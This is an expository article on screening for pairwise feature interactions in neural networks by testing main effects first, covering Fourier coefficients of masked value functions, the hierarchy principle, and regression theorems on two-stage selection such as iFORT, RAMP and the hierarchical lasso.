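# Screening for pairwise feature interactions in neural networks by testing main effects first

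## What an interaction is, and what screening is meant to save

Interaction attribution means finding which parts of an input a trained neural network uses in combination, and scoring each combination by how much it contributes to the output. It extends feature attribution, which scores the parts one at a time. The number of combinations grows quickly with input length, and main-effect-first screening is one way to keep the search manageable. An analyst scores each part individually, discards those with no visible effect, and tests pairs only among the rest. The procedure comes from regression, where statisticians fit a formula relating many measured variables to an outcome and also have too many pairs to test.

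The running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) shows why pairs matter. It is a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model classifies as positive. Hiding "never" makes the classification negative, since what remains is roughly "Her acting fails to impress". Popular methods that score words individually therefore assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", though neither word is positive by itself. The praise comes from their combination, which a list of single-word scores cannot represent.

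### Features, masks and the value function

A feature is one unit of the input whose influence an analyst wants to study, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch or a table column. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, with a neutral filler replacing the others. The value function f(S) is the network's output on one particular input when only the features in the set S remain. For a classifier, the output is usually the logit of a class, which is the raw score before conversion to a probability. For generated text, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the perplexity of the original answer, which measures how improbable that answer becomes when part of the input is hidden. An input with n features has 2ⁿ masks, and computing f for each mask takes one call to the model. Everything derived from f applies only to that one input, so the effect of a word in one review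 may not hold in another.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the remaining definitions. The rest of the sentence stays fixed, and the score for "positive" depends on the two words as follows.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| both | 3 |

The main effect of a feature is its effect averaged over the states of the other features. Adding "never" changes the score by −2 when "fails" is hidden and by +5 when "fails" is present, so its main effect is (−2 + 5)/2 = 1.5. Adding "fails" changes the score by −3 when "never" is hidden and by +4 when "never" is present, so its main effect is 0.5. Both main effects are positive even though each word on its own lowers the score, which is the misleading credit seen in the original example.

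The pairwise interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. It equals the change in one word's effect when the other word appears, 5 − (−2) = 7, or, from the four scores, 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) computes pairwise interactions this way, using four model calls with all other features at their actual values. The difference is zero whenever the output is a function of one feature plus a function of the other. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, 2025) cites a similar general definition, in which two variables interact when their joint effect cannot be written as a sum of two one-variable functions.

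With more than two features, the four-call difference can depend on which other features are masked. "Pairwise interaction" means the average of that difference over the masking states of the other features, unless another reference is stated.

### The Fourier expansion

Any value function has an exact expansion as a sum of simple terms, one for each set T of features:

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all sets T.

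The exponent counts how many members of T the mask keeps. Each term therefore equals +F(T) when that count is even and −F(T) when it is odd. The number F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the set, and one obtains it by averaging f(S) · (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all 2ⁿ masks. In the example:

- F(no words) = (1 − 1 − 2 + 3)/4 = 0.25
- F("never") = (1 + 1 − 2 − 3)/4 = −0.75
- F("fails") = (1 − 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = −0.25
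- F("never", "fails") = (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75

When both words are present, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair term does not, so the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.75 = 3, matching the table. Kang and colleagues derive the general conversion. The averaged main effect of a feature is −2 times its coefficient, and the averaged interaction of a pair is 4 times the pair's coefficient. In this example, the conversion gives 1.5, 0.5 and 7 again. The minus sign appears only because, by convention, keeping a feature flips the sign of its term.

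The expansion also shows how much an explanation leaves out. Over random masks the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant: 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 3.0625 = 3.6875. The interaction between the two words accounts for 83 per cent of this variance. Faithfulness (R²) is the share of the variance that an explanation reproduces, so the best explanation that uses only main effects has an R² of 0.17. It predicts a score of 0.75 for "never" without "fails", where the true score is −1.

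On their conference poster, Kang and colleagues show an explanation of the same review sentence. The term for the pair "never" and "fails" has size 0.70, larger than the terms for "never" (0.45) and "fails" (0.61) alone. The largest term, at 0.97, is for the triple "never", "fails" and "impress", so a search limited to pairs is already a simplification.

### The hierarchy principle

In the invented example, the interaction is 7 and the main effects are 1.5 and 0.5. Statisticians who expect a search for main effects to lead to such an interaction rely on the hierarchy principle, also known as heredity or marginality. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, state it for a regression formula with a coefficient for each variable and each product of two variables. Strong hierarchy allows a product to have a nonzero coefficient only if both of its variables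 have nonzero coefficients, while weak hierarchy requires this of at least one of them.

Bien and colleagues collect several reasons for the hierarchy principle, some of which support screening better than others. One, from the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, concerns the zero point of a scale. Suppose a formula contains the product of X₁ and X₂ but no separate term for X₁. Then X₁ has an effect except when X₂ equals zero. If X₂ is measured from a different zero, as temperature can be, a separate term for X₁ appears. In this sense, a missing main effect is a coincidence of how X₂ was coded, and hierarchy is the default.

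That is a good reason for writing formulas in a certain way, but it does little to guide a search. In the example, the effect of "never" is −2 if one hides "fails", 1.5 if one averages over it and 5 if one keeps it. If a mask kept "fails" with probability 2/7, the average effect would be zero. An interacting feature always has a nonzero main effect under some reference, but screening needs that effect to be large enough to detect under the reference actually in use.

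David Cox gave a reason that does bear on screening. He held that large main effects are more likely than small ones to lead to appreciable interactions. This is an empirical expectation and can fail. If the scores are changed to 2 when both words or neither are present and −2 when only one is, both main effects vanish while the interaction rises to 8. A third, practical argument is that a hierarchical formula reuses variables, so someone making a new prediction has fewer of them to measure. This matters to a clinic paying for blood tests, but it matters little for a network that receives the whole input anyway.

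Researchers also use "hierarchical" for a different idea: grouping words into phrases and sentences, and scoring the larger units before the smaller ones.

### The procedure and its cost

Hao and Zhang (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, describe the general two-stage method in regression. Stage one selects among main effects only, as if there were no interactions. Stage two considers the interactions of the variables that stage one selected. Carried over to a network, the procedure runs like this:

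1. Choose the features, the filler and the value function.
2. Estimate the main effect of every feature.
3. Keep the features whose main effect is detectable, or simply a fixed number with the largest effects.
4. Measure the interaction of every pair among the kept features.
5. Report the pairs whose interaction is large.

This version follows strong hierarchy. Under weak hierarchy, as Echarghaoui and Tibshirani describe it, a pair stays eligible if at least one of its features passed stage one.

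Discarding a useful feature in step 3 is worse than keeping a useless one. When step 3 already keeps 40 features, an extra useless one adds at most 41 model calls. But discarding a useful feature loses all its interactions, and no later step can recover them. Statisticians therefore want a one-sided guarantee from the first stage, called sure screening. It means that, with probability tending to one as the data grow, the first stage discards no feature that matters, however many useless ones it keeps. The guarantee holds only under conditions on the data.

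With the complete input as the reference, computing the four-call difference for every pair takes one model call on the whole input, one with each feature removed, and one with each pair removed. An input of 500 words has 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs, so the exhaustive search takes 1 + 500 + 124,750 = 125,251 calls. Screening down to 40 features leaves 780 pairs and takes 1 + 500 + 780 = 1,281 calls. At one second per call, that is about 21 minutes instead of nearly 35 hours.

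| Features | All pairs | 40 kept, weak hierarchy | 40 kept, strong hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,051 calls | 3,281 calls | 881 calls |
| 500 | 125,251 calls | 19,681 calls | 1,281 calls |
| 1,000 | 500,501 calls | 40,181 calls | 1,781 calls |

Most of the saving depends on the strong form. At 500 features, the strong form cuts the number of calls by a factor of 98, while the weak form cuts it by a factor of about six. The table also assumes that 40 features are enough at every input length. If the number of features worth keeping grows in proportion to the input length, the number of pairs in the second stage grows with the square of that length, and screening reduces the number of calls by only a constant factor.

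Removing one feature from the complete input does not measure its averaged main effect. For "never", removal gives 5, of which 1.5 is the main effect and 3.5 is half of the interaction with "fails". Estimating the averaged main effect requires many random masks, and the count above does not include that computation.

A two-stage search can also begin with something other than main effects. Oh ranks each feature by how much its effect in the full input differs from its effect alone, then computes pairwise interactions among the top 12. In tests on tree-based models with 50 features and five planted pairs, the full pairwise computation took 41 seconds per prediction and the two-stage version took 4.0 seconds. Both recovered the same share of true pairs. This saving does not depend on the hierarchy principle, which matters only when the first stage looks for main effects.

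### When interactions are not sparse

Interactions are sparse when a few of them account for nearly all of the interaction part of the output. Butler and colleagues find that about 200 Fourier coefficients are enough to preserve the faithfulness of their fitted explanations on film reviews and captioned images, even though the number of possible feature sets, each with its own coefficient, doubles with every added feature.

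Interactions are not sparse when the weight is spread over so many sets of features that no short list of sets reproduces the output. In the extreme case, all 124,750 pairs of words in a 500-word input have coefficients of equal size. Any list of 100 pairs then accounts for 0.08 per cent of the pairwise variance, and the pairs among any 40 words account for 0.6 per cent, so better screening cannot help.

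Screening can also fail when interactions are sparse. If each of the 500 words interacts with exactly one other word, only 250 pairs matter, or one in 499. But every word belongs to an important pair, so a first stage that keeps 40 words can retain at most 20 of those pairs. Screening requires the important interactions to involve only a few features, which is a stronger condition than having few important interactions.

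It is hard to tell from a short explanation how far real networks meet even the weaker requirement. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, the explanations that Kang and colleagues compute have about 100 terms on average and an R² of 0.76. For passages of the same length from DROP, a reading-comprehension test, they have about 57 terms and an R² of 0.48. The unexplained half of the variance may come from many small interactions, or from a few large ones that the method failed to find with the masks it had. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail where the output has no sparse structure.

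The case for main-effect-first screening on networks therefore depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether the initial stage keeps the right features when the interactions may be numerous and the features' main effects small. The second is whether screening actually saves model calls, since some estimators use each call for many pairs at once and so need far fewer than 125,251 calls even without it.

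## Theorems from regression on selecting main effects first

Statisticians have proved conditions under which a search for main effects alone keeps every variable that takes part in an interaction. The proofs concern the linear model with pairwise products:

Y = β₀ + Σ βⱼXⱼ + Σ γⱼₖXⱼXₖ + ε

Here X₁ to Xₚ are the measured variables, the second sum runs over all pairs with j ≤ k, and ε is random noise independent of the variables. In this literature, the squares Xⱼ² also count as interactions. The analyst has n observations and tries to find which coefficients β and γ are nonzero. With 5,000 variables, the formula has 12,507,500 coefficients besides the constant, while n may be a few hundred.

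Stage one instead fits Y = β₀ + Σ βⱼXⱼ + ε, which omits the products even though the analyst suspects that some γⱼₖ differ from zero. The omitted products become part of the error term and add noise. A product that is correlated with a variable also shifts that variable's coefficient.

As n grows, the stage-one estimates converge to the coefficients that minimise the expected squared error of the main-effects formula. A variable whose limiting coefficient is zero can pass stage one only by chance, however large the sample. Proving any guarantee therefore requires showing that every interacting variable has a nonzero limiting coefficient that is large enough to detect in a finite sample.

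### Turlach's counterexample

Efron and colleagues introduced least angle regression (LARS) in 2004. It builds a formula step by step, each time bringing in the variable most correlated with the part of Y still unexplained. They suggested in passing that one could fit main effects first and interactions afterwards. Turlach (2004), in *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, replied with an artificial example in which this fails. Ten independent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and five of them determine the response:

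Y = (X₁ − 0.5)² + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + ε

If U = X₁ − 0.5, then U is symmetric around zero, so E[U] and E[U³] are both zero and Cov(X₁, Y) = E[U³] − E[U]·E[U²] = 0. As X₁ increases, Y first falls and then rises by the same amount, so the best straight line through that curve is flat. Because the variables are independent, X₁ is also uncorrelated with the residual of Y after fitting the other variables.

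The missing term has a variance of 1/180, or about 0.0056, compared with 0.0025 for the noise. Once X₂ to X₅ are in the formula, it accounts for 69 per cent of the remaining variance.

Turlach simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 observations each and ran LARS on the main effects. The variables X₂ to X₅ always entered in the first four steps. X₁ entered fifth in about 25 per cent of the runs, while a variable with no effect would do so in about 17 per cent. In the other runs, X₁ entered at each of the last five steps about equally often. Turlach expected that an analyst would probably drop X₁ as unimportant even when it entered fifth.

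The term missed in this example is a square, but the same thing happens with products. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2016) considers Y = X₁X₂ + ε, where the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. Every variable then has zero correlation with Y, whatever the correlation between X₁ and X₂. The paper uses this case to motivate a method that does not rely on the hierarchy principle.

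Testing all terms from the start can also go wrong. Turlach gave LARS the ten main effects together with all 55 squares and products. In all 1,000 data sets, the first six terms to enter were the six products among X₂ to X₅, none of which is in the true formula. When variables range from 0 to 1, a product such as X₂X₅ rises with both of its variables and so stands in for their main effects.

Turlach then changed the algorithm so that adding a product to the formula also adds the variables in it. This version found X₂ to X₅ within three steps and picked up X₁ and its square consistently and early. Its formulas still obey hierarchy, but the search can consider a variable's interactions before that variable has shown a main effect. The counterexample is therefore evidence against the two-stage search order but not against hierarchical formulas.

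### Recoding a variable

McCullagh and Nelder's argument about the zero point of a scale matters for any theorem of this kind, because a main-effect coefficient can depend on where zero is. Hao and Zhang's 2015 note applies the argument to Turlach's formula. With X₁ measured from 0, the term (X₁ − 0.5)² equals X₁² − X₁ + 0.25, so the main-effect coefficient of X₁ is −1. The coefficient is 0 if X₁ is measured from 0.5 and +1 if it is measured from 1. All three formulas give the same predictions.

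The same argument can be written in symbols for products. Substituting X₂ = Z₂ + c turns β₁X₁ + γX₁X₂ into (β₁ + γc)X₁ + γX₁Z₂, which changes the main-effect coefficient but not γ. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant rescales γ without changing its sign. The presence of an interaction is therefore a property of the relationship, while the analyst's choice of zero can make a main-effect coefficient appear or vanish.

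Hao and Zhang conclude that βⱼ ≠ 0 is an unsuitable definition of an important main effect. They call Xⱼ important if

βⱼ² + Σₖ γⱼₖ² > 0,

that is, if the variable has either a main effect or at least one interaction. No change of zero or scale alters the answer. Under this definition both variables in an interaction are important automatically, so hierarchy holds by definition. The definition does nothing to make a variable easier to find: X₁ is important in Turlach's example and stage one still misses it. Its use is to fix the target, which is that stage one must keep every important variable.

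Theorems about the size of a main effect still have to specify how the variables are coded. Hao and Zhang measure each variable from its mean. The slope of Y with respect to Xⱼ is then βⱼ plus multiples of variables that average to zero, so βⱼ is the average slope, the regression counterpart of a feature's averaged main effect.

### When the wrong formula gives the right main effects

Hao and Zhang also prove that stage one recovers the true centred main effects if the variables have a symmetric joint distribution. Symmetric means that the values (x₁, …, xₚ), measured from their means, are exactly as likely as (−x₁, …, −xₚ). The average of any product of three variables is then zero, because reversing all the signs reverses the sign of the product. It follows that

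Cov(Xⱼ, XₖXₗ) = E[XⱼXₖXₗ] − E[Xⱼ]·E[XₖXₗ] = 0

for every choice of j, k and l. Now centre Y as well, and put all the centred interaction terms together with the noise into one remainder, ω. Since ω has no correlation with any variable, the expected squared error of a main-effects formula with coefficients bⱼ splits in two:

E[(Y − ΣbⱼXⱼ)²] = E[(Σ(βⱼ − bⱼ)Xⱼ)²] + E[ω²]

The choice of b affects only the first term on the right, and that term reaches its minimum of zero at b = β.

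The variables may be correlated, as jointly normal variables often are. If they are independent, products of two different variables do not shift the main-effect coefficients even without symmetry, because E[Xⱼ²Xₖ] = E[Xⱼ²]E[Xₖ] = 0. Squares of skewed variables can still shift them.

Symmetry ensures that stage one estimates the correct main effects, but those effects can still be zero. Hao and Zhang therefore assume strong hierarchy in the centred coding, which requires βⱼ ≠ 0 for every variable in an interaction. Turlach's variables are symmetric around 0.5, so stage one correctly estimates the main effect of X₁ as zero.

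Interactions can also hide a main effect. Shah (2012), in *Modelling Interactions in High-dimensional Data with Backtracking*, constructs a response Y from six variables and the three products X₁X₂, X₃X₄ and X₅X₆. All six variables have nonzero main effects, so strong hierarchy holds, and the main-effect coefficient of X₅ is the largest in magnitude, at −2. But the covariance between X₅ and the products exactly offsets the contribution of its own main effect, so X₅ is uncorrelated with Y. With 200 observations of 500 variables, a main-effects search selected many useless variables but never X₅. An analyst would have to include some of the interactions to detect the main effect of X₅.

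Screening by individual correlations assumes that a variable that matters jointly with others also matters on its own, which statisticians call partial faithfulness. *Consistent Estimation of Generalized Linear Models with High Dimensional Predictors* notes that this assumption may not always be realistic. It fails in Turlach's example because the main effect is zero, and in Shah's because something else cancels the main effect.

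### Sure screening with forward selection

The symmetry result holds for unlimited data. Hao and Zhang (2014), in *Interaction Screening for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Data*, extended it to finite samples of increasing size and gave the first proof of sure screening for a two-stage search. Their procedure, iFORT, uses forward selection, which repeatedly adds the variable that most reduces the squared error. The first stage selects main effects this way. The second stage keeps those main effects in the regression model, adds all squares and products of the selected variables to the candidates, and continues the selection.

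The theorem has four conditions:

- The variables are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normal and independent of them. Variables with similarly light tails and a symmetric joint distribution would also do.
- The eigenvalues of the variables' covariance matrix stay between two positive constants. This excludes variables that nearly duplicate a combination of others.
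- The smallest nonzero coefficient, whether of a main effect or an interaction, shrinks no faster than n⁻ᵇ, and the coefficient vector as a whole has bounded length.
- The number of nonzero coefficients grows no faster than nᵃ, and the logarithm of p no faster than nᵈ, where d is below 1/2 and d + 6a + 12b is below 1.

Under these conditions, if stage one takes at least a certain constant times n²ᵃ⁺⁴ᵇ steps, it selects every variable with a nonzero main effect with probability tending to one. If strong hierarchy also holds, a second stage of the same length captures every interaction with probability tending to one.

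The last condition allows many useless variables, since p may grow exponentially in a power of n, but it restricts the number of effects much more tightly. Even if the coefficients do not shrink at all, a must stay below 1/6, so a million times as much data allows fewer than ten times as many nonzero terms. These terms include the interactions, so the theorem does not cover a response with many interactions, even when few variables are involved. The limit on small effects is stricter still. If the number of terms stays constant, b must stay below 1/12, so halving the smallest coefficient takes more than 4,000 times as much data. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a search may succeed well outside them, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

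The theorem also doesn't give a sample size at which the guarantee begins to hold. In one of Hao and Zhang's simulations, ten of 5,000 normal variables have main effects of 2 or 3, and ten interactions among them have coefficients of 1 or 2. Strong hierarchy and symmetry both hold. With 400 observations, iFORT did not find all ten main effects in any of 100 runs, and it missed a third of them on average even at the lowest noise level.

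The rule for ending stage one is partly responsible, and Hao and Zhang suggest that a more lenient rule may do better. On the same data, a cruder first stage that ranked variables by their individual correlation with Y kept all ten in every run at the lowest noise level. But on another design, with 10,000 variables and a different pattern of correlations, the crude ranking kept all ten in 30 per cent of runs, against 68 per cent for iFORT. Such results follow the general pattern reported in *A benchmarking study of feature screening approaches across type 1 diabetes omics*, that the weaker the signal and the stronger the correlations among variables, the more variables one has to retain to keep the important ones.

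Hao and Zhang prefer a second procedure, iFORM, which has no separate stages. Once two variables are in the formula, their product becomes a candidate for the next step. An interaction that enters early no longer adds to the noise, so the weaker main effects are easier to detect. On the design with 5,000 variables, iFORM found all the main effects in every run at the two lower noise levels and in 94 per cent of runs at the highest. It found all ten interactions in 98 per cent of runs at the lowest noise level, but in only 37 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest. It took 16 seconds per data set, against 11 for iFORT, while forward selection on all 12.5 million terms could not run.

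### The lasso as a first stage, and RAMP

Most later work replaces forward selection with the lasso, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Hao, Feng and Zhang (2015), in *Model Selection for High Dimensional Quadratic Regression via Regularization*, prove a result for a two-stage lasso that shows more clearly how large a main effect must be.

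They again assume normal variables and a covariance matrix whose smallest relevant eigenvalue stays away from zero. They add the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the important variables can predict an unimportant one. The number of observations must also exceed a constant times s·log(p − s), where s is the number of important variables in the broad sense that includes interactions. Stage one then selects no unimportant variable, with probability close to one. It also selects every important variable, with the correct sign, provided that the smallest main effect among them exceeds the threshold

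g = C₁λ + C₂√(σ²s/n) + C₃‖γ‖√s / n^(1/3),

where λ is proportional to √((σ² + τ²)·log p / n). The constants depend on the correlations among the variables, σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² is the variance of the interaction part of the response, and ‖γ‖ is the length of the vector of interaction coefficients.

Interactions raise this threshold in two ways. They count as noise in λ, so interactions with three times the variance of the real noise double λ. They also appear in the last term, which shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The more a response depends on interactions, the larger the main effects must be for this theorem to guarantee finding them. The theorem doesn't need to state strong hierarchy as a separate condition, because the minimum is taken over all important variables and a single interacting variable without a main effect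 makes it zero.

RAMP, short for Regularization Algorithm under Marginality Principle, is the alternative that Hao and colleagues propose. At a very large λ the lasso selects nothing. The algorithm lowers λ in small steps and at each step does the following:

1. It takes as candidates all main effects, plus the squares and products of variables selected at the previous step.
2. It fits the lasso to these candidates at the current λ.
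3. It adds the variables of any selected interaction to the formula, and exempts them from the penalty from then on.

A weak-hierarchy version admits a product even if only one of its variables is already in the formula. Hao and colleagues illustrate the difference with Y = X₁ + 3X₆ + 4X₁X₃ + 5X₁X₆ + ε and 100 variables. The product X₁X₆ has the highest correlation with Y, but the strong version can't add it until it has selected both X₁ and X₆. The strong version selects X₁X₃ only very late, because X₃ has no main effect. The weak version selects X₆, X₁X₆, X₁ and X₁X₃ in that order.

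On the 5,000-variable design where iFORT failed, a two-stage lasso kept all ten main effects in 78 per cent of runs at the lowest noise level, and RAMP kept them in all runs. Shah's method, Backtracking, is similar. It adds the product of two variables to the candidates as soon as both have entered the model, then computes a new lasso path with the larger set while continuing the old paths. In Shah's example, the sixth path contained all the true terms, including X₅.

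iFORM, RAMP and Backtracking can therefore recover a main effect that other interactions conceal. They all need somewhere to start, however. The square of X₁ in Turlach's example becomes a candidate only after X₁ itself has entered, and X₁ enters only by chance. A pair of variables with no main effects is out of reach for the same reason, even under weak hierarchy.

### Fitting everything at once under hierarchy

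One-stage methods avoid this difficulty by estimating main effects and interactions together. The hierarchical lasso of Bien and colleagues penalises both kinds of coefficient and adds a constraint, which Boss, Rix and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Integrative Group Lasso (HiGLASSO) Framework for Analyzing Environmental Mixtures*, write as

Σₗ |γₖₗ| ≤ |βₖ| for every variable k, with γₖₗ = γₗₖ.

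The absolute values of a variable's interaction coefficients cannot add up to more than the absolute value of its main-effect coefficient, βₖ. If βₖ is zero, all interactions of that variable are therefore zero. Because of the symmetry requirement, an interaction can be nonzero only if both variables in the pair have nonzero main-effect coefficients.

The constraint can also increase main effects. When an interaction improves the fit enough, the optimisation raises the main-effect coefficients so that the constraint allows the interaction. A variable with no true main effect can thus enter the model because of its interaction, but its main-effect estimate is then distorted.

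Lim and Hastie's glinternet enforces strong hierarchy with a group penalty. Each pair of variables has a group of three coefficients, two for the main effects and one for the product, and the penalty depends on the length of the vector they form. This penalty keeps or discards all three together, so the model includes both main effects whenever it includes their interaction. Turlach's modified LARS uses the same idea.

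Hao and colleagues compared RAMP with the hierarchical lasso on 100 variables and 400 observations. Some of the ten true interactions involved a variable without a main effect, so only weak hierarchy held. The results at the lowest noise level were:

| Method | Runs finding all ten interactions | Terms selected (20 are real) | Seconds per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP, strong hierarchy | 0% | 19 | 37 |
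| RAMP, weak hierarchy | 99% | 21 | 47 |
| Hierarchical lasso, strong | 100% | 133 | 3,143 |
| Hierarchical lasso, weak | 100% | 127 | 296 |

Both strong methods report only hierarchical formulas, but their findings differ completely. RAMP uses hierarchy to choose which pairs to consider, so it misses the interactions that violate hierarchy. The hierarchical lasso considers every pair and uses hierarchy only to restrict what it reports. As a result, it reports more than a hundred false terms and takes about 85 times as long to run. With 200 variables, the strong hierarchical lasso took more than four hours per data set, while RAMP took 35 seconds.

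The saving from hierarchy is mainly one of computation. Ye and Yang (2018), in *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions*, ask how small the worst-case prediction error can be for an analyst with unlimited computing power. For r₁ main effects and r₂ interactions, they show that it is of the order of σ²/n times the larger of

r₁(1 + log(p/r₁)) and r₂(1 + log(K/r₂)),

where K is the number of pairs that the hierarchy assumption leaves eligible. Take 5,000 variables, ten main effects and ten interactions. Strong hierarchy leaves 45 eligible pairs, weak hierarchy about 50,000 and no hierarchy about 12.5 million, and the larger expression comes to 72, 95 and 150 respectively. Giving up the assumption multiplies the eligible pairs by more than 270,000 and, leaving constants aside, roughly doubles the unavoidable error. In other cases the three rates are the same. An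 analyst who could afford to examine every pair would lose fairly little by not assuming hierarchy.

### Are violations of hierarchy too rare to matter?

Hao and Zhang defend strong hierarchy as a mild assumption. With two variables, a formula has three coefficients, β₁, β₂ and γ, and it violates the assumption only if γ ≠ 0 and either β₁ or β₂ is zero. These violations lie on two planes in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Planes have no volume, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would violate the assumption with probability zero. They infer in their 2014 paper that iFORT works for a generic model.

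The argument is correct as geometry, but dismissing exact zeros as infinitely unlikely would also rule out sparsity, the condition that makes screening possible. Sparsity requires coefficients that are exactly zero, thousands of them in the examples above, so the set of sparse formulas also has zero volume. Real coefficients are not random draws from a continuous distribution, and a relationship can have exact zeros for a reason, as when a response depends only on whether two quantities match.

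The more practical objection is that stage one misses main effects below a threshold, and these have positive probability even when main effects of exactly zero do not. Suppose that coefficients are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that strong hierarchy holds with probability one, and that stage one detects main effects larger than 0.1 in size. It then has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one variable in a given pair, and a 35 per cent chance of detecting all of ten interacting variables. If the threshold is 0.3, these figures are 51 and 3 per cent.

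Hao and colleagues simulated the effect on an actual search. The response is a yes-or-no outcome whose log-odds are β₁X₁ + 3X₆ + 3X₁₀ + 3X₁X₆ + 3X₆X₁₀, with 2,000 variables and 400 observations. When β₁ is 2 or 3, the two-stage lasso keeps all three variables in every run. When β₁ is 1, it keeps all three in 45 per cent of runs and finds both interactions in the same 45 per cent. In all these cases, X₁X₆ is equally strong and hierarchy holds. RAMP finds both interactions in 92 per cent of runs at β₁ = 1, because X₆X₁₀ can enter first and reduce the noise. Hao and colleagues concede that in some applications certain main effects may be too weak to select before the interactions are in the formula.

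The defence also depends on how the variables are coded. Ye and Yang point out that a heredity condition is meaningless without specifying how the variables are measured. Moving a variable's zero point can make a missing main-effect coefficient nonzero, but it doesn't change the correlations that stage one uses. How often interacting variables have detectable main effects in the centred coding is an empirical question.

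### The assumptions to check

The guarantees for main-effect-first screening rest on these assumptions:

1. The response is a sum of main effects, pairwise terms and independent noise. The theorems do not cover interactions among three or more variables.
2. The centred variables have a symmetric joint distribution, or at least no correlation between any variable and any product. The finite-sample proofs also need light tails, and the lasso results need a normal distribution or a close relative of it.
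3. No variable nearly duplicates a combination of others. For the lasso, the important variables must also not predict an unimportant one too well.
4. Few coefficients differ from zero, with interactions included in the count. In the iFORT theorem their number must grow more slowly than the sixth root of n.
5. Every variable in an interaction has a nonzero main effect in the centred coding.
6. Each of those main effects exceeds a detection threshold, which for the lasso rises with the total strength of the interactions.
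7. The observations are independent draws, and there are enough of them for a limit theorem to be informative. The constants that would settle what counts as enough are unknown in practice.
8. Stage one retains enough variables. The theorem for iFORT specifies a minimum number of steps, while an actual analysis relies on a stopping rule that may end the search too early.

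## What the theorems imply when the response is a network that can be queried

An analyst studying a network chooses the masks and can compute the output for any of them, whereas in most regression studies the analyst has to take the variables as they come and hope that their distribution meets a theorem's conditions. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, point out that learning applications often lack this kind of query access. An analyst who has it no longer needs to rely on luck for most of the eight assumptions above to hold.

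### What random masks guarantee

Suppose each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Let xᵢ be −1 if the mask keeps feature i and +1 if the mask hides it. Each term of the Fourier expansion is then F(T) times the product of the xᵢ for i in T, so the expansion is a regression formula with main effects, pairwise products and products of three or more variables.

The masks are symmetric by design, because reversing all the signs turns a mask into its complement, which is just as likely. By Hao and Zhang's proposition, stage one therefore estimates the true main effects. Independence gives the stronger result that no two terms are correlated, because the product of two different terms is itself a product of some of the xᵢ and averages to zero. Shah's example, in which correlations with the products hid a variable's main effect, therefore cannot occur under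 such masks. Squared terms are not a problem either, because xᵢ² always equals 1.

Most of the other assumptions also hold or become the analyst's choice. Interactions among three or more features, which the theorems leave out, are uncorrelated with the main effects and only add noise. No column of the masks nearly duplicates a combination of others. The masks are independent draws, and only the compute needed for model calls limits their number. The lasso theorem requires normal variables, so it does not apply directly, but with independent masks the analyst can estimate a main effect without the lasso by averaging f·xᵢ over the masks.

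Three assumptions remain that no choice of random masks can secure: hierarchy, sparsity, and main effects large enough to detect.

The design also has a drawback, because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the network normally processes. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) raise this objection for groups of neurons, each treated as either on or off. They consider uniformly random patterns practically useless for learning how a network behaves in normal operation. They therefore set the function to zero on every pattern outside the normal range, so that only realistic patterns contribute to the Fourier coefficients.

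This remedy can confound main effects with interactions, as an example of theirs shows. Only four of the 32 patterns of five features are realistic, and in those four X₃ = X₄ = X₁X₂, while X₅ never changes. The output equals both X₃ and the product X₁X₂, so the two cannot be distinguished using realistic data alone. Symmetry would rule out this perfect correlation between a single feature and a product of two others. Reing and colleagues add a test that rejects a feature if it is redundant with those already in the set. An analyst therefore has to choose between true main effects on partly unrealistic inputs and confounded ones on realistic inputs.

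A compromise is to hide fewer features, for example by having each mask keep each feature with probability 0.9, still independently. The centred variables remain uncorrelated with the products of other variables, so stage one estimates a true main effect, on inputs closer to the network's normal inputs. But it is a different main effect, because the average now gives more weight to states in which the other features are present.

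### AND, OR and XOR

A two-feature example shows most clearly why this choice matters. The output below is 0 or 1, and each first-stage score is the effect of keeping one feature instead of hiding it. The features are interchangeable, so both have the same score.

| Output is 1 when the mask keeps | Removal from the full input | Addition to the empty input | Average over masks | Pairwise interaction |
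|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at least one feature (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| exactly one feature (XOR) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Each way of scoring features misses one of the three interactions completely. Removal misses OR, which describes redundancy, because deleting one of two sentences that state the same fact does not change the output. Addition misses AND, because adding only one half of a two-part clue to an empty text has no effect. The average over masks detects both but misses XOR, where a feature raises the output as often as it lowers it.

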